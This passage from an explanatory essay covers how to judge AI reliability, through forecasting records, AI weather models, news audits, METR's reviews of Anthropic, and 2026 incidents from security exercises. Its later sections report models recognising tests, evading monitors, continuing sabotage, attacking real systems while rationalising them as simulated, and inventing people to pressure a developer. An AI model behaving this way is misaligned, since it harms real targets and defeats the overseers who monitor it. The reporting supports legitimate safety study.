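This growth with n is much slower than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep n at 256 and gain security by increasing k. Even against the weakest versions in use, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is vastly more computation than attacks that were already impractical. The panel advised organisations to continue adopting the standards.

It also expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and considers the key question to be whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. The proof does not show whether they will. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself became less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices, the kind the standards use. AI models also did part of the work on the panel's estimate of the effort the attack requires, so even the experts relied partly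 on the kind of system whose result they were assessing.

Machine checking still saved the experts a difficult search for errors in the proof. When the researcher Yilei Chen claimed in April 2024 to have found a quantum attack on lattices, experts took eight days to find the error, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. Lean would have rejected a proof with such an error, so in 2026 the experts could concentrate on what the result meant.

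Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers. That claim rests on a search, and Lean can't certify that a search was thorough. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. Without those details, outsiders can't judge how likely the search was to find a weakness if there was one.

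## Track records of systems in use

People build a track record for a whole system by writing down its predictions and later comparing them with what happened. This tests the system against the world, whereas a machine-checked proof about a river's equations doesn't show whether the equations fit the river. People don't have to look inside the system, and unlike researchers who test models on chess, they don't need to know the right answers in advance. A system with a badly mistaken world model may be right about one event by luck, but it is unlikely to give good probabilities for hundreds of different events.

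### Scoring a record

One outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If the flood adviser gives a 30% chance of high water on Tuesday and the river rises, 30% may still have been the right figure. People therefore score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

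Here p is the stated probability of an event, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose three forecasters predict each day whether the river will pass a mark on the bridge. All three pick the right outcome on 80 days out of 100.

| Forecaster | Stated confidence in the outcome they pick | Brier score |
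|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 80% every day | 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 99% every day | 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.99² ≈ 0.196 |
| Calibrated and better informed | 100% on 60 days (always right), 50% on 40 days (right on half) | 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.10 |

Two forecasters with equal hit rates can have different Brier scores, because the Brier score penalises overconfidence and rewards knowing which days are uncertain. It also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate, since saying q when the true chance is p adds a penalty of (q − p)² to their expected score.

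If an event is rare, a forecaster can get a low Brier score just by giving it a low probability every time. Forecasters therefore often report skill, which is the improvement over some reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (system's score / reference score)

### Forecasting world events

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The benchmark takes some of its questions from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and generates others from databases of prices, armed conflicts and economic statistics.

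In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions, which often concern one-off events where past frequencies are less help. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had put the human lead at 0.017 Brier points and had not projected parity until November.

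"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", because a system that was slightly better or worse could easily produce the same results. The human forecasts also date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares steadily improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

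Because the people and the newest systems answered different questions, the benchmark adjusts scores for difficulty, and this calculation can greatly affect the results. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported Brier scores on platform questions of about 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system. By August, according to *The copier line*, the superforecasters' adjusted score was about 0.060, although they had made no new forecasts. Newly resolved questions or a change in the calculation must explain the difference, and either could also have changed the AI systems' scores. The human score on platform questions is based on only 57 of them.

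When many systems compete, some will do well by luck, as one superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected. If 20 systems were each slightly worse than the human forecasters, but each had an independent 5% chance of outscoring them anyway, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, but only one did a month later, when more questions had resolved.

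Tournament results agree with the benchmark. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that as recently as the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters decisively beat a team of the best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons. Short tournaments are especially noisy. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that, over 50 questions, a forecaster with substantial random errors would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

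The benchmark and the tournaments have different weaknesses, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast such events about as well as the best human forecasters.

### When the answers leak

Testing systems on past events is much quicker than waiting for new ones, but the systems may have access to the outcomes. A model trained in 2026 may have read about a flood in 2025, and a system with a search engine may find an article about repairs to a bridge the flood damaged. A correct forecast would then show only that the system had found the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming that language models match superforecasters relied on questions that had already resolved. Metaculus (2026) argues that its benchmark resists this problem because nobody knows the answers yet.

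A small leak of answers into a forecasting test can look like substantial progress. On ForecastBench, where lower scores are better, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117, and the best model a year later scored 0.102. If the older model had already known the answers to 13% of the questions, its score would have improved by the same amount. Developers still rerun old questions using snapshots of past data, which helps them improve their systems quickly, but they have to keep every later document out of the snapshot.

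A system can copy other forecasters even when its predictions are scored against later outcomes. In Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), leading models added almost no information to the public price on a busy prediction market, while superforecasters added much more in the one round that included them. Copying a good market is a sensible way to be accurate, but the system's record then partly measures the market's accuracy. That makes it weaker evidence for questions with no market, such as whether the meadow will flood.

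### AI weather forecasts

Among learned world models, weather models have the clearest track record. They forecast the whole globe every day, people can check each forecast within days, and the forecasts don't affect the weather.

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for each storm every six hours and scores them all after the season. It compares them with a simple statistical model that uses a storm's current motion and the typical behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current atmosphere. The centre's official forecasts of where Atlantic storms would be in 2025 were wrong by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind's model did slightly better than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. It was also the most accurate public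 model of storm tracks in 2026 up to 6 September, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

A record like this may still reveal little about how well a system forecasts the most extreme storms. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the AI model FourCastNet, one trained on all the weather from 1979 to 2015 and the other on the same data without any strong tropical cyclones (Category 3 to 5). The two versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, so a record of everyday forecasts would not have distinguished them.

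The two versions gave very different forecasts for Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023. A cyclone is stronger when the pressure at its centre is lower. Almost all the full version's forecasts reached a pressure below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. The forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980, and nothing indicated that they were unreliable. The results were similar across 20 such storms. Versions whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean did much better on that ocean's storms, which suggests that they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. An adviser might learn about extreme floods from other valleys, if those floods work in the same way.

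### Weather that breaks records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) tested AI models on real heat, cold and wind that exceeded anything seen in the same place and month from 1979 to 2017. Most of the AI models predicted temperature better overall than HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For the record-breaking events, HRES did better at almost every lead time, and the AI models' errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. The researchers concluded that the AI models had a structural problem with extrapolation.

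Studies published in October dispute that conclusion. The AI models in the April study each gave a single forecast, and their training had rewarded predictions close to the average of the possible outcomes. If 38°C and 42°C are equally likely, such a model should predict 40°C. If the existing record is 41°C, the model will not forecast a new one, even if it has correctly learned that there is a 50% chance of breaking it. HRES instead simulates one possible outcome, which may be the extreme one.

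Judging models mainly on records that did occur also hides false alarms. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, whose authors include the lead author of the April study, counted both kinds of error for 2022. Their percentages imply the following figures for every 100 heat records that occurred:

| Model | Records it forecast correctly | False alarms |
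|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 99 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 30 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18 | 18 |

HRES ranked first when the score ignored false alarms, but ranked below all the AI models at longer ranges when the score penalised false alarms heavily. Which ranking is right depends on how the user weighs missed records against false alarms. HRES catches 26 more records than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms, so it is the better choice for someone who thinks a missed record is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

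A fairer comparison is between ensembles, which are sets of forecasts whose spread gives a probability. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that when predicting record heat three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score, which measures the error in probability forecasts, 24% lower than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 was also well calibrated, in that records occurred about as often as it predicted. They occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted.

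Even the ground truth for heat records is uncertain. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, but share only 317,268. In tests by Wessel and colleagues, the AI models clearly won on the reconstruction used to fine-tune them, but not consistently on the other. The researchers therefore also tested the models against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. On these measurements, WeatherNext 2's skill was 10% or 19%, depending on the time of day, and about half the records were hotter than all of its forecasts.

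A good score on a rare event can also come mostly from days when the event didn't occur. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested AI and physics-based ensembles on heat that broke records by increasingly large margins, and the AI models' advantage grew with the margin. At the largest margin, WeatherNext 2's Brier score two days ahead was 52.8% better than the physics-based ensemble's. But the physics-based ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times too often, and WeatherNext 2 gained by giving fewer false warnings. In the 28 cases where the heat arrived, WeatherNext 2's error on a related measure was 17.9% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. The AI models did better when extreme cold occurred, and the results for wind were mixed.

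A model that is good at one part of a forecast may be worse at another. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for 41 storms from 2025 and found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted the location better than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of them. It still tended to underestimate peak winds. Individual models can also change their forecasts sharply from one run to the next, as the hurricane centre's operations chief explains in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The centre's specialists decide which models to trust for each storm and blend them.

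### Checking answers about the news

People who know a subject can check an assistant's factual answers immediately. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out such a check with the BBC for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages.

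According to an EBU press release (2025), 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. If errors were independent, someone who asked ten questions would have an 89% chance of getting at least one such answer. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing. An answer with a bad source may still be true, but the user loses the easiest way to check it.

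The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, although the EBU cautions that its results, which come from many broadcasters, are not directly comparable with the BBC's. Developers have released new models since October 2025, so the 20% figure is weak evidence about today's assistants. The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences and so have an interest in finding faults, but the journalists who cover a news story are among the people best placed to check it.

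AI assistants rarely give probabilities when they answer questions about the news, so this kind of audit can count errors but can't measure calibration. Readers learn how often the assistants were wrong, but not which answers to doubt.

### How far a good record reaches

A long, accurate record is good evidence that the same version of a system will probably do about as well on new questions of the same kind under similar conditions. For a reliabilist, that can be enough to justify relying on it. Any broader conclusion requires an assumption that the record doesn't establish. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past experience is a guide to the future only if the future resembles the past, and that past experience can't prove this without assuming it. In practice, people can often give reasons to expect a resemblance, though not in every respect. For example, they can count on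 water continuing to run downhill, but a marsh may dry out.

Once the landowner has drained the marsh, the valley is no longer the one in which the adviser built its record. The gauge at the bridge can reveal that change in an ordinary winter, but some changes have no effect in ordinary conditions. A new road embankment that blocks only very high water would not affect the adviser's record until the first great flood.

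For rare events, the wrong forecaster can have the better record. After ten years without a flood on the meadow, an adviser that said 1% every year has a Brier score of 0.0001, a consultant who said 3% has a score of 0.0009, and somebody who called a flood impossible has a perfect score of 0. A good record on ordinary high water doesn't show who is right about floods either, since the two versions of FourCastNet had similar everyday records but very different forecasts for Hurricane Lee.

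Other outcomes are known too late to help. A system can appear on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard about ten days after submission, once enough questions have resolved, but the council wants to know whether houses on the meadow will be safe for decades. The council could ask the adviser for predictions it can check sooner, such as how much silt will build up under the bridge by next spring. These would test part of the adviser's model of the river, though perhaps not the part that matters in an extreme flood.

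Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the adviser gives a 60% chance that Mill Street will flood, the council opens the sluice gate in time, and the street stays dry. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would have got at 50%, even though it may have prevented the flood. And if the council never builds where the adviser expects damage, it will never find out whether houses there would have been damaged.

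The council could ask for two forecasts, one with the gate open and one with it shut, and score the one whose condition came about. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like these than on ordinary ones, and that experts still think the systems are worse at them than top superforecasters. Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead the council about the gate's effect. If the council opens the gate only in the worst storms, Mill Street may flood more often when the gate is open, even though opening it always helps. To learn the gate's effect, the council would have to vary its decisions in otherwise similar storms, which it could safely do only in minor ones.

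Finally, a developer may replace a system before its record is long enough to measure its accuracy well. If the clerk scores one forecast a week and a new version arrives every six months, each version gets 26 scores. An adviser that is right 80% of the time could easily have a hit rate anywhere from about 65% to 95% over those 26 forecasts. Systems also change after researchers test them. The three October studies of record-breaking weather all used forecasts for 2022, and the European Centre has since increased the resolution of its physics-based ensemble.

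A developer can test a new version of a system on past events, though its training data may have included the outcomes. The developer can also run the old and new versions side by side for a while. Reviewers can then concentrate on the cases where the forecasts differ, but this comparison won't reveal errors that both versions make.

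## Outside audits and incident investigations

Finding errors that every version of an adviser shares takes a deliberate search, preferably by someone outside the company that sells it. Outside auditors now do this for some of the largest AI systems. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 also left detailed records of how AI models behaved when they were wrong about their surroundings.

### How much access an audit needs

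In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only send questions to a system will miss faults and struggle to explain the ones they find. Auditors who have the model's weights can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, examine the model's internal activity, and retrain it briefly to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show. Documents and source code can also show what the developer did and didn't test.

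*The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026) replies that permission to deploy a system should depend on checks of the system in a specific use. Similarly, a hospital requires evidence that a surgeon can do a particular operation, but doesn't examine the surgeon's brain. On this view, the council might approve its adviser for ordinary winter warnings after checking it on those, but not for decisions about the meadow.

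The two positions are partly compatible. Casper and colleagues don't claim that white-box access is sufficient, and they discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards because they accept that wider access makes leaks more likely. The comparison with surgeons supports more than black-box testing, since a hospital can also read a surgeon's case notes and talk to colleagues. Both approaches are still limited by the shortage of extreme floods with known outcomes.

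In recent audits, much of the benefit of access has come from documents, internal systems and unreleased models. For example, METR (2026) placed a researcher inside Anthropic for several weeks to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher, playing an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have detected the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Questioning Claude through a chat window could not have established either the weakness or the reason it mattered less than it seemed.

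### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk several times, with increasing access. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. Two reviews from the autumn of 2026 show what greater access can add, although they addressed different questions.

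| | Review of 20 October | Review of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low? | How much is AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic? |
| Main evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff |
| Conclusion | Probably yes, but the report does not adequately support it | Progress is about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI |
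| What the public could not see | Examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker | Much of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review examined a report in which Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

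METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had similarly found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion. Reviews like these can show that a company's argument is weak. They are less useful for determining whether its conclusion is true, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion and reviewers see mainly the evidence the company chose to present.

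METR's staff gathered evidence themselves for the November review. From 12 August to 29 October, they had access to measurements of how Anthropic trained its models, the computing power it used, test results for unreleased models and interviews with employees, according to METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. They estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

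Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that one model had brought a sudden jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The results for unreleased internal models rule out that reading. This supports the case for wider access, though the decisive information was test scores, which auditors can use without examining any weights.

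Anthropic had the right to redact all non-public information from the November review, and said its redactions removed material that could help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether the redactions affected the evidence behind them. The redactions did affect that evidence. Among other things, Anthropic removed the analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further. METR added a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its earlier report on four companies, by contrast, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted.

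METR acknowledges that the redactions leave the public relying on its judgement far more than would be ideal. This matters more because the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it, and other experts might have read it differently. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, has argued that access is not evidence. In the November review, for example, METR got evidence from its access, while everyone else, like Hardwig's driver listening to the mechanic, got only a reason to think METR had evidence.

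That position can be reasonable if the auditor is competent and independent. Independence depends partly on who pays, but a publicly funded auditor can still rely on companies for access. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to a government department, yet it gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements with the companies, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. A company that disliked its findings could refuse to renew the agreement.

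If a company can veto publication and would use that power only to block unfavourable findings, the veto makes favourable reviews weaker evidence without weakening any unfavourable reviews that still appear. The problem is smaller if auditors can tell readers that they had to remove something important, as METR could in November.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's, can notice things that nobody thought to put in a report. But after months with the company's engineers, they may come to share the engineers' assumptions, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence that the engineers are right.

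### When a model can recognise a test

Even an auditor with excellent access usually has to infer how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in tests. Evaluation awareness weakens this inference. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests. It fails at a rate p when it takes a situation to be real and at a rate q when it recognises a test. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − r) × p + r × q

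If a model recognises 90% of tests and never fails those, but fails 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real, auditors will measure a failure rate of 1%. More tests of the same kind will only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

Recognising tests can also make a system much more likely to produce clean results. A system that normally fails on 1% of questions would have a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 independent questions without a failure. If it recognised 95% of the questions as tests and behaved perfectly on those, the chance would rise to 77%.

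OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Signs that a model recognises tests make good results harder to interpret, but they don't prove that its other results are misleading, because a model can recognise a test without behaving differently.

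Auditors can try to make tests more realistic, or start a model partway through a task. In one set of tests, AISI checked whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution about these results because models are becoming more aware of evaluations and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. The zero for Opus 4.7 could mean that it was less inclined to sabotage or that it was better at spotting the test.

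A model needs an accurate belief about its surroundings to recognise a test, and it can also mistake a real situation for one. If the town's sluice controller took a real flood for the annual drill, it might leave the gate shut to see what happened. Several AI models made this kind of mistake in 2026.

### Real systems mistaken for an exercise

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face, Anthropic looked for similar events in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Each model was doing a security exercise in which it had to find secret information held by a fictional company. Each was told in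 its instructions that it had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration it did.

The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic says the search missed them because it relied on an AI agent, which it used because there were many transcripts and it was in a hurry to disclose. Although the search covered a large number of transcripts, it could not find this incident because it did not include the transcripts that contained it.

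Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four again is only a modest test of the search. A search with an independent 50% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the investigators already knew what these four looked like. The search would also have missed any incident whose transcript showed none of the signs used in the initial scan.

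### Working out what a model believed

Finding the transcripts was easier than interpreting them. In July, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic made much the same claims in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back. In September, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

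The September assessment concentrates on Claude Mythos 5, whose case worried Anthropic most. The investigators used five methods.

| What investigators did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Read the model's written reasoning | It treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet 1% of the time and as part of the simulation 72% of the time. Otherwise it ignored the question |
| Showed each piece of evidence to a fresh copy of the model | The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems |
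| Paused the transcript and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems | It acknowledged this up to about 88% of the time just after choosing a harmful plan, but only about 15% of the time some 200 actions later |
| Added evidence that the internet was real, then let the model continue | Just before it committed to the plan, it became far more likely to say the target might be real (88%, up from 11%) but no less likely to act |
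| Used a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words | In 19% of the steps where the model called its surroundings simulated, the description indicated that they were real |

The gap between 1% and 79% shows that the model could recognise the evidence when shown it in isolation. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to Mythos 5, because the fresh copies didn't see the earlier part of the transcript. That part included an assurance that there was no internet access, which was a good reason to doubt early signs of access.

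The assurance did not justify doubting the evidence of a real internet indefinitely. Suppose it made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each new piece of evidence was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent pieces, the odds would slightly favour the real internet. Mythos 5 saw far more evidence than that and never ran a systematic test. It could keep its view only by supposing that the simulation was elaborate enough to produce whatever it saw. No evidence could falsify that belief, and it would be extraordinary for the organisers of an exercise to build a copy of the whole internet.

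The model's answers also depended on details that didn't affect what was true. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when investigators described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. When investigators asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew its earlier admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. Anthropic notes that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of a belief.

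Whether the target was real seems to have made some difference to the model's behavior, but it seems to have taken very strong evidence to make the model stop. When investigators inserted a line stating that the system was on the public internet, the model never went ahead by its original route, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The experiment with added evidence is consistent with this, because a model can say that a target might be real while still treating it as probably not real.

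Another experiment may explain why ordinary evidence had so little effect. Investigators reminded Mythos 5 that it must not touch any system outside the exercise. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to keep going also shaped how the model interpreted evidence.

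The readings of internal activity are the weakest evidence, because the tool can produce made-up content. A second tool found that words expressing uncertainty, such as "perhaps", were active at 11.6% of positions when the model called its surroundings simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive alone and weakly suggestive when combined with the others. Its investigators trusted the written reasoning and the answers to questions more, despite their flaws, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

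The evidence strongly suggests that Mythos 5 did not weigh the signs fairly, but it doesn't show that the model knew the truth and lied. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and used the term "biased reasoning" for the way it interpreted evidence to favour what it was already doing. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News in *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* that the fourth incident involved a model that was "fundamentally confused" and acting on a mistaken worldview. The two descriptions could both be accurate, because biased reasoning can keep a model confused.

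### Different mistakes in similar transcripts

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When investigators asked, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said it had permission 75% of the time. Adding a record that showed the business was years old barely changed how often the model interacted with the company's system, from 69% to 67%. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. An investigator who asked only whether the model knew its target was real would have missed the belief that mattered here, which was about permission.

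An unreleased research model recognised that it was inside a real company's system and stopped, which at first looked reassuring. In July, Anthropic noted that this was its most recent model and that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. The warning was justified, because when investigators reran the model from the same point, it backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

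The research model's stated principles were also a poor predictor of its behavior. It said no in 225 of 300 cases when asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 of those 225 cases it carried on with the task, usually avoiding its own principle by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon a task that had become impossible, but a fault prevented it from stopping. It treated the outside systems as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning, though it never described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic has examined this case less closely than the others.

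Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause. Training plausibly contributed, because much of it takes place in simulations, and a model that is unsure whether its surroundings are real may have learned to assume they aren't. That assumption was correct in training, just as the flood adviser's assumption about the marsh was correct until a landowner drained it.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed how severe the problem was. The company had never run a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the exercise was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope, so in Srivastava's terms, the tests never included the critical condition.

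The incidents also exposed a weakness in monitoring. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught what Mythos 5 did. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real. When investigators showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Yet written reasoning helped expose lies in the experiments described earlier, and the monitor would probably have missed the harm in the research model's case if that model had not mentioned it in its reasoning.

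METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. The initial eight-week agreement lets it see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. Anthropic has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outside researchers can study it and challenge interpretations of it directly, which they can't do with the redacted parts of the November review.

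### The case at Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI saw similar behaviour in its own tests at the end of July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of security exercises with seven models. This time AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, as was then normal in its security tests, to measure what the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

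Nine runs out of 43 is 21%. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. Even if they had been, the true rate for Mythos 5 under those conditions could be from about 11% to 35%, so the actual range should be wider. Some runs also had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. We can therefore infer little from the 21% about how often the model would do such things elsewhere.

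In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a real software developer to accept harmful code. The developer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning. At one point, the agent judged it more likely that the year really was 2026 and that the website it was using was "genuinely real". Although it was largely right about the internet, it apparently still decided that the developers were part of the exercise, and it acted on that false belief. AISI's first report described the evidence about the agent's beliefs as mixed.

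AISI's researchers later recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. According to The Indian Express, the rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier actions, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

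This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an unambiguous statement made the same model stop. The two teams used different tasks, and the position of the information may also matter. Anthropic placed its statement in the latest output the model had read, whereas AISI placed its correction in a summary of the past. Anthropic's experiment with reminders suggests that information affects the model much less after a few turns. If this explanation is right, investigators who ask a model what it believes should also check how long the answer keeps affecting its behavior.

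Both teams faced the problem that a model in a recreated incident is right when it concludes that its surroundings are simulated, unlike in the original incidents. In Anthropic's recreation of the security exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the situation was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to act harmfully when they reached it.

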